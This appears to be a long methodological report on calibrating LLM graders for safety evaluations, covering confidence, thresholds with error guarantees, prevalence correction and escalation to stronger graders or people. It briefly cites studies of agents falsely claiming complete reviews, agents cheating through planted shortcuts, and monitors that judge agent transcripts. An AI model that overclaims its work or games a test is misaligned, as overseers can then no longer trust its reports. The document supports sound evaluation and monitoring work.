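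The same problem may affect comparisons between tested models. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, sent harmful requests to 12 models, first plainly and then inside published jailbreak templates. A single classifier graded the replies, and one person rechecked about 80 per model. The classifier's average confidence was only weakly correlated with its agreement with that person (0.31, not statistically significant).

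Agreement varied by model, from a kappa of 0.71 for replies by Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, to 0.91 for replies by Qwen2.5-72B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the rechecked replies were typical, that means about 11 disagreements in 80 replies for the smallest model and one in 80 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kappa fell as the jailbreak success rate rose (r = −0.96), so the classifier was least reliable on the most vulnerable models. One likely reason is that these models gave more muddled replies. For example, 31% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's replies to the jailbreak prompts were neither a clear refusal nor clear compliance.

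Pal concludes that confidence does not indicate this unreliability, but 12 models are too few to be sure. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.31 runs from about −0.3 to 0.75, so average confidence could be useless or quite informative. Each kappa also depends on one reviewer and a small sample. The result does not contradict Safety-Flag, because Pal compared averages and did not test whether confidence identified the wrong verdicts among any one model's replies.

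Stronger evidence that average confidence is uninformative comes from outside safety. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models could choose the correct answer from each of 350 pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Accuracy ranged from 20% to 77%, but estimated average stated confidence was between 82% and 95% for 13 of the 14 models. The estimate adds each model's calibration error to its accuracy, which assumes that the error was all overconfidence. Mistral-Nemo was the least accurate and, by this estimate, the most confident.

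The figures slightly overstate how badly calibrated these models were. Six of them scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the scoring probably penalised other faults as well as wrong choices, such as changing the answer when the order of the pair changed. Even so, a grader that reports 90% confidence could be right most of the time or less than half the time, and the only way to find out is to test it on labelled cases.

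### Grading the same case repeatedly

Recent graders can be very consistent. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review large sets of files and checked whether they had opened every file. In 774 runs, the agent had left some unopened. Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of these runs eight times on whether the agent's report admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed a complete review. All eight verdicts agreed in 705 runs (91.1%).

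The other 69 runs would be sensible candidates for human review. In 43 of them, the grader's verdicts were split between an omission and a false claim, which is a fine distinction. Choosing one of the eight verdicts at random for each run changed every reported rate by less than a percentage point, so random variation in the grader's verdicts hardly affected the overall results.

The grader had an easier task than most safety graders do. Software had already identified which files the agent had opened, so the grader only had to interpret the agent's report, without searching a transcript for what the agent had done.

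This test used no human labels, so it measures consistency, not accuracy. In one run, an agent opened 21 of 240 files and wrote that it had "cross-checked" all 240. Smyth and colleagues count this as an omission because "cross-checked" is ambiguous. Another reader could call it a false claim, and running the grader again wouldn't settle which reading is right.

If each case has one right verdict and two runs of a grader disagree on a case, at least one of them is wrong. Two runs that disagree on 10% of cases therefore have an average error rate of at least 5%. If they never disagree, the error rate could still be anything from 0% to 100%.

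### Disagreement between graders

Different models tend to disagree with each other more than one model disagrees with itself. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a test of general-purpose judging, repeated runs of the same model agreed 86% of the time, but different models agreed only 76% of the time. If each case has one right answer, at least one of two disagreeing models must be wrong, so 24% disagreement implies an average error rate of at least 12%. Repeated runs of a single model would reveal only part of this error.

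High agreement can also be misleading when nearly every verdict is the same. Two graders that each passed 95% of cases at random would agree about 90% of the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* corrects for this with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two graders. Six graders agreed on the safety of English responses about violence and similar topics 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. On financial advice and other regulated matters, they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, which is no better than chance.

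Claude Haiku 4.5 judged most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that an AI model should not give it. GPT-4o mini, which had written the responses, gave every one the same safety verdict in all six languages, evidently "safe". The two graders can't both be right about most of the responses, so at least one was often wrong. GPT-4o mini's perfect consistency is not evidence that its verdicts were correct, and the study has no trusted labels for checking either grader. The instructions may partly explain the disagreement, since they asked whether a response was safe without giving a detailed policy on regulated advice.

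Disagreement between graders may say more about how contested a case is than about whether a particular verdict is wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) finds that 13 models disagreed with each other more on texts that also divided human coders. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tried to predict which of 1,000 social media comments would divide human raters most when they judged hate speech. They used GPT-5.4 Nano and compared several signals:

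| Signal | AUROC for predicting high human disagreement |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence of one grader | 0.61 |
| Agreement over ten runs of one grader | 0.64 |
| Split of votes among five graders with different instructions | 0.66 |
| Votes combined with the similarity of the graders' written reasons | 0.72 |

The five graders were the same model, each instructed to emphasise a different concern, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The last signal sorts cases by whether the graders agreed and whether they gave similar reasons. Wawer and Chudziak suggest that when graders give similar reasons but reach opposite verdicts, they may be weighing the same considerations differently. Such a case probably needs a clearer rubric or a decision about values.

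These AUROC figures don't measure how well the signals identify wrong verdicts, because people can disagree about a comment when no verdict is clearly wrong, and a grader can get an easy case wrong. An evaluator who wants to use a signal to find mistakes still has to test it against trusted verdicts on cases that the rubric settles.

### The newest graders

Few tests appear to compare the confidence of late-2026 frontier graders with trusted labels on safety material. Smyth and colleagues tested a strong recent grader but measured only consistency. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.6 with six people who labelled a total of 90 responses for rubric violations. The model agreed with them 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), about as closely as they agreed with each other.

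Such agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the model was less confident when it was wrong. Ninety cases are too few to measure this precisely. At that rate of agreement, they would include only about 12 disagreements, so an AUROC of 0.80 would have a margin of error of more than 0.1. Better graders make fewer errors, so testing their confidence this way takes more labelled cases.

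The closest evidence for a newer model's confidence comes from law. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna 1,000 legal questions and asked for an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100. In a version where no option was correct and the model should have abstained, it still picked one 60% of the time. Its average confidence in those wrong picks was 91%, and its calibration error was 0.29.

The scores were still useful. Abstaining whenever stated confidence fell below 90% reduced wrong picks about as much as having a specialised decision model check the answers. But an evaluator who treated stated confidence as the actual chance of being right would have set a much lower threshold, and finding the right one requires labelled data. GPT-6 Luna is much newer than the general models in Safety-Flag, so the overconfidence found in Safety-Flag may not be limited to older models, although legal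 questions with no correct option are an unusually hard test.

Newer graders may also lack token probabilities, the signal that worked best in Safety-Flag. Hu could not obtain them for GPT-5.4 mini, so the benchmark has only that model's verdicts and stated confidence. Where token probabilities are available, reasoning may make them less useful. In Hu's tests, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons before it decides, had an error rate of 18.5%, close to Gemma-2-9B's 17.3%, but its area under the risk-coverage curve was worse, at 0.121 compared with 0.082. This is one comparison between two different models, but it fits the concern that a token probability measured after the reasoning is a poor indicator of whether the reasoning was right.

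## Setting the thresholds on labelled cases

Because graders are usually overconfident, an evaluator has to find the right thresholds on a labelled set, in this order:

1. Draw cases at random from those the grader will judge, and have people label them without seeing its verdicts.
2. Split the labelled cases into three parts.
3. Fit the confidence scale on the first part, for instance with Platt scaling.
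4. Choose the thresholds on the second part.
5. Measure the error rates at those thresholds on the third part, and change nothing afterwards.

The model, prompt and rubric must stay the same throughout.

### Why the labelled set needs splitting

Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, fitted the confidence scale and chose the threshold on the same cases. The grader was a small model that answered questions about business records, such as how severe a security incident was. The threshold was meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers at or below 10%. That rate was 9.2% on the 1,000 answers used for fitting, but 14.0% on 1,000 new ones.

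The new cases were no harder. The scale came from isotonic regression, which can bend to fit almost any rising curve, and it had adapted to accidents of the fitting data. It gave low confidence to many of the errors in that data, so the threshold seemed to catch more errors than it really could. A single temperature, which has much less freedom, gave an error rate of 9.4% on the fitting data and 10.0% on the new answers. (The labels came from another AI model and the records were synthetic, but the flaw in the procedure doesn't depend on that.)

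Even fitting a temperature requires a reasonable number of labelled cases. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) fitted one for each of three tasks, using only 32 to 64 labelled judgments per task. On two, the rescaled probabilities fitted new cases worse than the original probabilities did.

The split should keep related cases together. If an evaluation collects ten responses to each prompt, the grader may misjudge all ten for the same reason, so dividing them between the two parts would make the check too easy. Related cases also carry less information than the same number of independent ones. Nandakishore had five answers per record, and allowing for the relation between them widened the margin of error by about 19%.

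Ideally, people label the final part of the cases only after the grader is fixed. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) did this when choosing a grader to detect lies. On each of two 30-item sets, a candidate had to reach a kappa of at least 0.70, and annotators could reject at most 15% of its "lie" verdicts. The annotators labelled the second set after the researchers had settled the prompt. A 30-item set can expose a bad grader, but it can't establish a low error rate. A grader with 4 wrong "lie" verdicts out of 30 would meet the 15% limit, although its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 28%.

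If the thresholds fail the final check, the evaluator needs fresh cases for the next attempt. If the evaluator keeps trying new thresholds on the same cases, one will eventually pass by luck.

Mistakes in the labels can also reduce coverage sharply. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) flipped 10% of the labels used to set a threshold for Llama-3.1-70B. Coverage on one benchmark fell from 93% to 14% because the flipped labels made many correct verdicts look wrong, which tightened the threshold.

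Labelling mistakes do more damage when unsafe cases are rare. Suppose people correctly label all 200 unsafe responses in the running example but also mark 1% of the 9,800 safe ones as unsafe. That adds 98 wrong labels, so about a third of the responses labelled unsafe are actually safe, and a grader that rightly passes them appears to miss violations. A second person should check at least every unsafe label.

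### Correcting for prevalence

A scale that is well calibrated on a benchmark where half the cases are unsafe will give probabilities that are far too high in the running example, where only 2% are unsafe.

The correction is easiest with odds, p / (1 − p). On the balanced benchmark, the odds that a random response is unsafe are 1 to 1, and a score of 0.90 raises them to 9 to 1. The score has multiplied the odds by 9. In the running example, the odds start at 2 to 98, so the same score raises them to 18 to 98, which is a probability of 0.155. In general, if π is the prevalence,

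new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] ÷ [π_old / (1 − π_old)].

With the cost-based thresholds for perfect reviewers (pass below 0.025, fail above 0.75), the correction changes most decisions:

| Score fitted on a half-unsafe set | Decision without correction | Probability at 2% prevalence | Decision with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Review | 0.020 | Pass |
| 0.60 | Review | 0.030 | Review |
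| 0.90 | Fail | 0.155 | Review |
| 0.99 | Fail | 0.67 | Review |
| 0.995 | Fail | 0.80 | Fail |

Without the correction, the grader would fail many safe responses and send others to reviewers when it should pass them. The correction subtracts the same amount, about 3.9, from every logit. Platt scaling can do this through its extra term b, but temperature scaling can't because it only rescales the logits.

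The evaluator also needs to know the prevalence, which is often what the evaluation is meant to measure. A modest random sample is usually enough. If 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen responses are unsafe, the 95% confidence interval for prevalence runs from 1.2% to 3.1%. A response that scores 0.90 then has a probability of being unsafe between about 0.10 and 0.22, and it should go to review at either end of that range.

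The formula assumes that only the mix of safe and unsafe cases has changed. It will be inaccurate if the benchmark contains blatant violations and the real evaluation contains subtle ones, because the grader will probably give the subtle ones lower scores. Some of the labelled cases should therefore come from the real evaluation, even when most come from a benchmark.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

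A threshold can have a low error rate on the labelled cases just by luck. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) therefore requires an upper bound on the error rate, rather than the measured rate, to meet the target.

Suppose a threshold accepts n labelled cases and k of those verdicts are wrong. The upper bound is the largest true error rate R at which k or fewer errors would still have a probability of at least δ:

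upper bound = max { R : P(Binomial(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ }.

If δ is 0.05, any error rate above the Clopper–Pearson bound would produce k or fewer errors in n cases less than 5% of the time. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* gives the bound as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, which standard software can compute.

The bound is valid for one threshold chosen in advance. An evaluator who tries a hundred thresholds and keeps the most convenient one is more likely to choose one that met the target by chance. Jung and colleagues avoid this by fixing a list of thresholds and testing them in order, starting with the strictest. They stop at the first threshold whose upper bound exceeds the target and use the one before it.

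This works because the procedure can go wrong only by accepting a threshold whose true error rate is too high. To do so, it must first accept the earliest such threshold on the list, which happens with probability at most δ. Later thresholds add no risk, since the procedure reaches them only after making that mistake.

Here is how it could work for a safety grader. The evaluator wants the grader to pass at most 5% of unsafe responses, sets δ to 0.05 and has 150 labelled unsafe responses for choosing the pass threshold. (The numbers are invented.)

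| Pass responses with p below | Unsafe responses passed | Measured rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0% | 2.0% | Continue |
| 0.003 | 1 | 0.7% | 3.1% | Continue |
| 0.005 | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | Continue |
| 0.01 | 5 | 3.3% | 6.9% | Stop |

The grader should pass responses with p below 0.005. Judging by the measured rate alone, the evaluator would have chosen 0.01.

The guarantee applies to the procedure for setting the threshold. If many evaluators each drew their own labelled set and set δ to 0.05, at least 95% of them would get a threshold whose true error rate was within the target. The guarantee doesn't mean that any single verdict is 95% likely to be right, and it doesn't cover subgroups of cases, such as those involving one type of harm.

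Geifman and El-Yaniv's earlier method, selection with guaranteed risk, uses the same kind of bound but searches for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range. It divides δ among the tests in this search, which makes each test stricter. With δ at 0.05, a single test needs 299 accepted cases without an error to show that the error rate is at most 1%. If ten tests share that δ equally, each needs 528. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* searches over many pairs of thresholds, so its guarantee for a fixed pair doesn't automatically cover the pair it selects. A more conservative version divides δ by the number of pairs.

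### The summarisation experiment

Jung and colleagues tested their method on pairs of summaries of online posts, where the grader had to predict which summary people preferred. They wanted the accepted verdicts to agree with people at least 90% of the time, and set δ to 0.1. They used 500 labelled pairs to set the thresholds, measured agreement on the rest, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. Their system tried Mistral-7B first, then GPT-3.5, then GPT-4, moving to the next model whenever a model's confidence was too low.

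| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the 90% target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no abstention | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, accepting any confidence of at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4, threshold based on the measured error rate | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| *Trust or Escalate* | 55.7% | 90.8% |

Thresholds set by treating GPT-4's confidence as accurate met the target less than half the time. Thresholds set on labelled data without the upper bound did little better, because a threshold that only just meets the target on one set of cases has roughly an even chance of missing it on another. The full method met the target about as often as guaranteed in theory.

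The runs that missed the target missed it by little. The version of *Trust or Escalate* submitted for review reports that agreement ranged from 88.6% to 92.4% across the 1,000 runs. It also reports that raising the target from 80% to 95% reduced coverage from 77.9% to 28.9%.

Coverage depends on how well the confidence score ranks errors, and the researchers introduced a score called simulated annotators. They prompt the model five times, each time with five examples of how a particular person judged other pairs, and average the resulting probabilities. If the answers differ, the average is closer to 0.5. For a safety grader, the examples would be individual raters' verdicts under the rubric.

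On one chat benchmark, this cut GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723. But examples with random labels produced most of the gain, with a calibration error of 0.113 and an AUROC of 0.705. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from varying the prompt, and only a little from imitating real people.

### Later tests

The models in this experiment are now very dated, and judging preferences differs from judging safety. A preference grader chooses between two answers that are about equally likely to be the better one. In most safety evaluations, one verdict is right far more often than the other.

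Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, repeated the test with somewhat newer open-weight models, a target of 85% and the same δ. With a sequence of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and gpt-oss-120b, simulated annotators met the target in 90.8% of runs on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, but in only 46.9% on HH-RLHF, which includes judgments of harmlessness. With a second sequence, starting with Mistral-7B, they met it in 37.0% of runs on HH-RLHF. A confidence score that the researchers trained for the purpose raised the two HH-RLHF figures to only 51.6% and 42.8%.

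When Jin and colleagues used the models' ordinary probabilities as confidence, the first sequence accepted 58.6% of HH-RLHF cases and missed the target in all 1,000 runs. They attribute such failures to confidence scores that don't always rise with human agreement. This can't be the whole explanation, because testing thresholds in a fixed order is valid for any score, and a bad score should reduce coverage rather than break the guarantee. Missing the target in every run should be practically impossible with random splits of the same data, so the experiment probably departed from the theorem's conditions somewhere. An evaluator could make the same kind of mistake without noticing, which is a good reason to check the thresholds on a separate part of the labelled set.

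*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that a model whose overall error rate exceeds the target can meet it only by abstaining heavily. If a share μ of all verdicts is wrong and the target error rate is α, the grader must abstain on at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of cases, even if its confidence score ranks every error below every correct verdict. GPT-4 was right on about 79% of the summary pairs, so a perfect confidence score would have allowed 88% coverage at the 90% target, but the actual system covered 56%.

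### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal risk control offers a weaker guarantee that needs fewer labelled cases. It keeps the expected error within the target, averaged over all the labelled sets that the evaluator might have drawn. To limit the share of unsafe responses that the grader passes, the evaluator takes n labelled unsafe responses and chooses the most lenient pass threshold that satisfies

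(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where k is the number of those responses that the grader would pass. With a limit of 1%, 99 unsafe responses are enough if the grader passes none of them.

But about 37% of such labelled sets would produce a threshold that lets through more than 1% of unsafe responses. The other thresholds let through less, so the average is 1%. That average may be acceptable for a team that often recalibrates its grader and cares about the long run. A team that sets its thresholds once, before a major release decision, has more reason to want the stronger guarantee.

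Researchers have used conformal risk control to decide when graders should abstain. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) combines the scores of several graders before setting the threshold, since a better score could allow more coverage.

Badshah and colleagues use a similar rule for the error rate among accepted verdicts. A threshold qualifies if (k + 1) / m ≤ α, where m is the number of accepted cases. With a target of 10%, average error rates were within the limit on every benchmark. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons, the averages for the two models were 9.4% and 9.5%. But the error rate varied between splits with a standard deviation of 3 to 4 percentage points, so it must have exceeded 10% on many of them. Coverage on this benchmark was only 14% for one model and 20% for the other.

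The theorem behind this rule also seems too strong. If every verdict has an 11% chance of being wrong, whatever its confidence, no threshold can reduce the error rate to 10%. Some labelled sets will still satisfy the rule by luck, and the grader will then issue verdicts anyway. The experiments show only that the rule can work well on average.

### How many labelled cases it takes

Suppose an evaluator wants 95% confidence that a grader passes at most 1% of unsafe responses. A grader that passes exactly 1% has a 0.99^n chance of passing none of n unsafe responses. This chance first falls below 5% when n is 299, so the evaluator needs 299 labelled unsafe responses, and the grader must not pass any of them. If 2% of responses are unsafe, finding that many takes about 15,000 randomly chosen responses, more than the running example contains.

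| Limit on the share of unsafe cases passed | Unsafe cases needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses | Random cases needed at 2% prevalence, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 | 1,450 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 14,950 |

These are minimum numbers, and a good grader can still fail the test. A grader that really passes 0.5% of unsafe responses, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299. The evaluator should plan for a few misses or start with a looser limit.

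Showing that at most 1% of the grader's *passes* are unsafe is much easier, because it takes 299 randomly chosen passes with no unsafe response among them, and passes are plentiful. But this is a far weaker claim. In the running example with abstention, the grader passes 8,900 responses. If 1% of them were unsafe, that would be 89 responses, nearly half of all the unsafe ones. To show by sampling passes that the grader passes at most 1% of the unsafe responses, the evaluator would have to check about 13,300 passes without finding an unsafe one.

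The share of passes that are unsafe indicates how far to trust a pass, and the share of unsafe cases that pass measures how well the grader detects harm. The first depends heavily on how common unsafe cases are, so a grader can look good on it simply because the tested model rarely misbehaves.

### Oversampling unsafe cases

Labelling 15,000 responses to find 299 unsafe ones is expensive, so evaluators may deliberately label more of the cases that are likely to be unsafe. They then have to weight each labelled case by the number of cases it represents.

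In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), two graders judged 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One of the researchers labelled all 252 disagreements and a sample of 252 of the 2,748 agreements, so each labelled agreement counts for about 11 cases and each disagreement for one. With these weights, one of the graders agreed with the human labels 91.4% of the time. Without them, its agreement would have appeared to be about 77%, because the disagreements, which were the hardest cases, made up half of the labelled set but only 8% of the data.

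In the running example, the evaluator could label 300 passes, 300 abstentions and all 300 fails:

| Grader's decision | All cases | Labelled cases | Weight | Unsafe cases expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 8,900 | 300 | 29.7 | 0.7 |
| Abstain | 800 | 300 | 2.7 | 22.5 |
| Fail | 300 | 300 | 1 | 120 |

This should find about 143 unsafe responses, compared with 18 in a random sample of 900. Without weights, the estimated prevalence would be 16%, but weighting corrects it to 2%. The evaluator should use the same weights when fitting the confidence scale, or the scale will have the prevalence problem described above.

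Nearly all the extra unsafe responses are ones the grader didn't pass, so they help set the fail threshold but reveal little about false passes. About half the time, the 300 labelled passes would contain no unsafe response, and the estimated share of unsafe responses that pass would be zero. If they contained one, it would represent about 30, and the estimate would be 14%.

To learn about false passes, the evaluator has to find unsafe responses without relying on the grader being tested. The evaluator could use a different grader to flag suspicious passes, or oversample prompts that often lead to harmful answers. The sample must still include some randomly chosen passes, because both graders may miss the same violations. Writing unsafe examples by hand takes less work, but they may be easier to recognise than real ones.

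The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that every case had the same chance of selection, so an evaluator can't apply it directly to weighted counts but can calculate a bound for each group and then combine them. For example, if the 300 labelled passes contain no unsafe responses, the 95% upper bound is still 88 unsafe responses among all 8,900 passes.

### Separate limits for errors and harms

A guarantee on overall error doesn't separately limit false passes, so the evaluator should set the pass threshold using labelled unsafe cases and the fail threshold using labelled safe cases, which are rarely scarce.

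The simplest way to make both limits hold with 95% confidence is to set δ to 0.025 for each. This raises the number of unsafe cases needed for a 1% limit from 299 to 368.

Harm categories may need separate thresholds too. At the threshold Nandakishore chose, 8.6% of the accepted answers about invoices were wrong, compared with 14.7% of those about security incidents. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) recommends calibrating separately for each domain and measure, and found that graders differed most from people on measures of safety.

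The number of labelled cases needed quickly becomes impractical. With five categories, a 1% limit for each and 95% confidence in all five together, the evaluator needs 459 unsafe cases per category. Even if the categories were equally common, finding those 2,295 cases would take about 115,000 random responses at 2% prevalence. If only 8 of the labelled responses concern weapons, a grader that catches all 8 could still pass up to 31% of such responses.

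If there are too few cases, an evaluator can accept a looser limit or pool categories in which the grader makes similar mistakes. For the most serious harms, it may be better not to let the grader pass anything by itself until there is enough evidence to set a threshold.

### Whether future cases resemble the labelled ones

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, though small departures may be harmless. Jung and colleagues set thresholds on conversations with one group of chatbots and tested them on conversations with different chatbots. The thresholds still met the target in more than 90% of runs, but coverage fell from 63% to 55% when the target was 85%.

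Larger differences can break the guarantee completely. Badshah and colleagues set a threshold for a 10% error rate on RewardBench, where the grader did well, and applied it to harder cases from Chatbot Arena. For one model, 20% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. Thresholds set on Chatbot Arena were needlessly strict for RewardBench. A new tested model, language or type of attack could cause a similar change in a safety evaluation, so after each one evaluators need a fresh random sample of labelled cases before relying on the old thresholds.

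## Sending abstentions to a stronger grader or a person

In the running example, the grader abstains on 800 of the 10,000 responses. A person who spends six minutes on each would need 80 hours to judge them. *JEV-as-a-Judge* puts the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at roughly $12 per 1,000 judgments, so a strong AI grader could judge all 800 for about $10. It therefore makes sense to try a stronger grader first and send people only the cases it can't settle.

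Strong graders are this cheap only on short texts. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent about $400,000 on AI analysis when it investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long.

### Cascades of graders

In a cascade, a cheap grader settles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. *JEV-as-a-Judge* tests a cascade that starts with JEV, a commercial service from the company TypeSafe. JEV writes no reasoning and returns only a verdict with a probability for each permitted label. It costs $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, 277 times less than GPT-6. All four researchers behind the test work at Carnegie Mellon University, not at TypeSafe. (OpenAI, whose model is the expensive grader, gave them API credits.)

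JEV's main task was to choose the better of two responses. It judged each pair in both orders, and if the average probability of its choice was at least 0.9, the choice stood. Otherwise GPT-6 judged the pair without seeing JEV's output, and GPT-6's verdict was final. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, while JudgeBench covers harder questions of knowledge, logic, mathematics and code:

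| Test pairs | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | Cascade | Pairs sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| Both together (1,610) | 90.9% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 31.5% | 41% |
| Live test on new material (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The cascade could beat GPT-6 on RewardBench because the two graders make different mistakes. The headline saving of 59% mostly reflects RewardBench, which supplied 83% of the pairs. In the live test, the researchers picked new material on which JEV was weak and set stricter thresholds (0.95 and 0.99) using 100 labelled pairs from each of two sources. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but saved only a quarter of the cost, since a cascade can't save much when the cheap grader is bad at the task.

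How well this works for safety verdicts probably depends on how much the grader has to work out. JEV roughly matched GPT-6 at preferring refusals of harmful requests (96.5% against 94.5%) and at preferring answers to requests that deserved one (88.3% against 89.9%). It trailed by 13 points on code and 28 on logic puzzles, which take more reasoning. An evaluator should therefore expect to escalate many more cases when the grader must decide whether exploit code would run than when it must decide whether a response contains a slur.

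JEV's confidence separated its correct verdicts from its errors fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.88 on RewardBench, 0.83 on a test of factual answers and 0.73 on JudgeBench. On a separate set of pairs in which the worse answer was written more elaborately, the AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.84 when both answers had the same style. So a polished bad answer can mislead the grader and make it less likely to escalate. On 200 general responses that JEV had to check for false statements without reference text, the AUROC was 0.498, which is about chance, so no confidence threshold would have helped.

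A stronger grader also can't fix the mistakes it shares with the cheap one. On the full set of 350 JudgeBench pairs, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors and repeated the other 15. On the 311 items across the main benchmarks that at least 10 of 13 other AI graders got wrong, JEV and GPT-6 each scored only 9.6%, though many of those items had questionable labels. JEV trailed GPT-6 only on moderately hard items, so those are the ones worth escalating.

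The most expensive grader isn't necessarily the best one to send abstentions to. GPT-5.6 Sol was 1.1 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 on the main benchmarks, at half the price. An evaluator should compare candidates on its own labelled cases and check that they will accept the material. Hall and Thompson tried to use Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 to audit agent transcripts, and both refused.

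In the JEV cascade, the second grader's verdict is always final. For safety work, it seems better to give the stronger grader its own thresholds and let it abstain too. If it settled 500 of the 800 responses in the running example, people would have 300 left to review, which would take 30 hours.

### Looking for more evidence

A grader that lacks a fact may be able to look it up instead of passing the case to a stronger grader. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* describes a fact-checking method with two stages, each with its own uncertainty threshold. If the first verdict is too uncertain, the system adds the titles, snippets and URLs of the top web search results to the prompt and has the same model judge again. If the second verdict is also too uncertain, the case should go to human review, though the researchers did not carry out that step.

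The method kept errors among accepted verdicts within the target and covered substantially more cases than either stage alone. The tests used four sets of general-knowledge questions and small graders, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. With the largest grader and a target error rate of 20%, the first stage settled about 45% of the cases on one question set, and the system had to run searches to grade the other 55%. A safety team would probably want a much lower error rate, which would mean more searches and more abstentions.

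The error guarantee covers both stages for any pair of thresholds fixed in advance. This holds because the uncertainty scores and the thresholds completely determine where each case goes. The accepted verdicts therefore still behave like independent draws with a single error rate, so the usual upper bound applies.

But the error rate covers both stages combined. Suppose the first stage accepts 600 verdicts, 20 of them wrong, and the second accepts 200, 30 of them wrong. The combined error rate is 6.25%, which would satisfy a 10% limit if its upper bound were also within 10%. Yet 15% of the verdicts reached after a search, which are the difficult cases, are wrong. An evaluator who cares about the difficult cases should set a separate limit for the second stage.

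For agent transcripts, the missing evidence is usually in a log or a database rather than on the web. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) describes a useful way to test whether such evidence helps. Each monitor judges the same run twice, once with only the task and the agent's final report, and once with the complete record of actions and results added. If the extra record rarely changes a verdict, fetching it has little value. The study also marks everything the agent wrote as untrusted, a sensible precaution when the agent may have an interest in the verdict.

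### Review when graders disagree

An evaluator can also run two graders on every case and send people the disagreements. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and uses Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to judge whether agents cheated by taking them. The graders agreed on 93.6% of runs (κ = 0.87). At that rate, two graders would disagree on 640 of the 10,000 responses in the running example, and people would need 64 hours to settle those cases.

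Some disagreements between graders don't need a person to review each case. On one family of tasks, in which the data held nothing for a model to learn, kappa between the two graders was only 0.52 because they allowed for different amounts of random noise. Someone should write a noise limit into the rubric and regrade those runs.

Graders can also agree on a wrong verdict. People labelled 31 of the *BAITBENCH* runs without seeing the graders' verdicts. On 23 of these runs, the two graders had agreed and both they and the people had given clear verdicts, but the people disagreed with the graders on five. The researchers had deliberately picked difficult runs, so the graders' usual error rate is surely lower than 5 in 23. Still, a rule that sent people only the runs on which the graders disagreed with each other would have missed all five.

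A second opinion is most useful when the grader's confidence doesn't reveal its inconsistency. A grader that compares two responses can get one by judging them again in the opposite order. JEV changed its choice on 95 of 1,850 pairs when the order was reversed, but it had been at least 90% confident on only 3 of those, so a 90% confidence threshold would already have escalated the other 92. Gemini 3.1 Pro was at least 90% confident on about half of its reversals. Averaging the two orders raised Gemini's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91 but made almost no difference for JEV.

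### When there are more cases than hours

Suppose nobody has run a stronger grader and reviewers have 40 hours for the 800 abstentions. They can judge 400. To see which 400, suppose that a later evaluation also produces 800 abstentions, and that the probabilities attached to them are accurate. With the earlier costs (200 for a false pass, 20 for a false failure and 5 for a review), and with perfect reviewers, the choice looks like this:

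| Probability of being unsafe | Responses | Best verdict without review | Expected cost per response without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 400 | Pass | 8 |
| 0.08 | 300 | Pass | 16 |
| 0.20 | 100 | Fail | 16 |

If only cost mattered, people should review all 800 for a total of 4,000, since a review costs 5 and every verdict without one costs more. If reviewers have only 40 hours, they should take the bottom two rows and let the grader pass the top one, for a total of 5,200. If they reviewed the top row instead, the total would be 8,400.

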